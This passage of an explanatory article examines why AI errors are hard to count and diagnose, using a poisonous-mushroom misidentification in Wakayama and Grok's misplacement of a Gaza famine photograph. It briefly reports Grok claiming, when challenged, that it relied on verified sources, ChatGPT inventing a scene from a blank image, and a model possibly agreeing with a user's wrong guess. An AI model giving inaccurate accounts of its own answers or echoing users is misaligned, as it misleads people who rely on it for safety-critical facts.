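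Mistakes by an agent could be even harder to recognise. If an agent misread a screenshot and deleted the wrong customer's account, the company's records might show an ordinary deletion by an authorised user. Even if someone reported the case to a database, classifying it under OWASP's misinformation category would not show whether the agent had misread a picture or a document.

### Why reports cannot give a rate

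The number of reports depends on several things besides how often a model is wrong:

reports = uses × p(false answer) × p(harm, given a false answer) × p(report, given harm)

Two invented examples show how much this matters. In both, the databases would receive ten reports.

| | Product A | Product B |
|---|---|---|
| Questions about pictures | 1,000,000 | 10,000 |
| False answers | 1% | 10% |
| False answers that cause harm | 1% | 10% |
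| Harms that someone reports | 10% | 10% |
| Reports | 10 | 10 |
| Risk of harm per question | 0.01% | 1% |

Product B is a hundred times as dangerous per question, but a list of incidents would make the products look equally risky. For the Wakayama case, one would need to know how many foragers had asked the same AI about tsukiyotake and how many it had correctly warned.

Reported failures are difficult to count. Al-Monitor, Digital Journal and the Bangkok Post all carried the same AFP story about Grok, so a count of articles would include one error several times. A count of database entries can be too low, because one entry may cover several events. OECD's *Grok AI Spreads Misinformation and Antisemitic Content* (2025) puts the Gaza photograph in the same entry as antisemitic posts and the launch of an app for children.

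Tests do provide failure rates, because the number of photographs is known. One study in *npj Science of Food* gave 12 mushroom identification tools more than 100 photographs. *Mushroom foragers warned against using AI apps for identification* reports that the best tool failed almost one time in seven and the worst more than nine times in ten. In September 2026, the company Quesma tested newer general-purpose models on 1,040 photographs of 55 species. Gemini 3.8 Flash was best at recognising species, but in an earlier round of the tests, models had classified a worrying number of poisonous mushrooms as edible.

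Quesma let the models return only a table of five likely species, with no room for doubts or warnings. That makes the models easy to compare, but a real user might get a warning with the answer, as the Doubao user apparently did. Tests like this can measure how often a model misidentifies a mushroom, and incident reports at least show that some people will eat the mushroom anyway.

### Finding the cause afterwards

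The Wakayama health office could establish what had poisoned the man because it had the leftover mushrooms, a chemical test and a doctor's report. Its published findings do not address why an AI had called the mushrooms edible. The photograph may not have shown the features that distinguish the species, or the model may have confused the species with a more common one. If the man mentioned shiitake in his question, the model may have agreed with him.

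The Gaza photographs pose a similar problem. Diesbach told AFP that Grok's biases align with the ideology of its owner, Elon Musk. But The Sun Malaysia reports that Le Chat, from the French company Mistral, also placed the photograph of Mariam Dawwas in Yemen, which counts against an explanation specific to Musk's company. Both models might have learned from similar collections of famine photographs, or Le Chat might have found Grok's widely shared answer online and repeated it.

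Diesbach also called chatbots "black boxes" whose reasons for an answer are unclear. As an outside expert, he couldn't examine Grok's activations or records, so his remark is weaker evidence than a finding by investigators who had full access to a model and still couldn't explain its error. Neither the Gaza nor the Wakayama case has produced such a finding.

Asking a model about its error cannot replace an investigation. When users challenged Grok, it replied that it relied on verified sources. After ChatGPT invented a picture from Gangwar's blank image, it called the result "a hallucinated scene" and agreed that it should have pointed out the problem. That description was correct but obvious from the blank image, and it does not explain why ChatGPT generated a scene.

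Investigators could learn a good deal without understanding any neurons if they had the original picture, the full conversation and the same version of the model. In the Wakayama case, the public record doesn't include the name of the AI. With the necessary material, investigators could ask about the mushrooms again without mentioning shiitake, or show Le Chat the Gaza photograph with web search switched off. If the answer changed consistently over many attempts, they would know what had triggered the error. To find out why it did, they would have to examine the model's internals, where the main obstacle would be the lack of reliable explanations.
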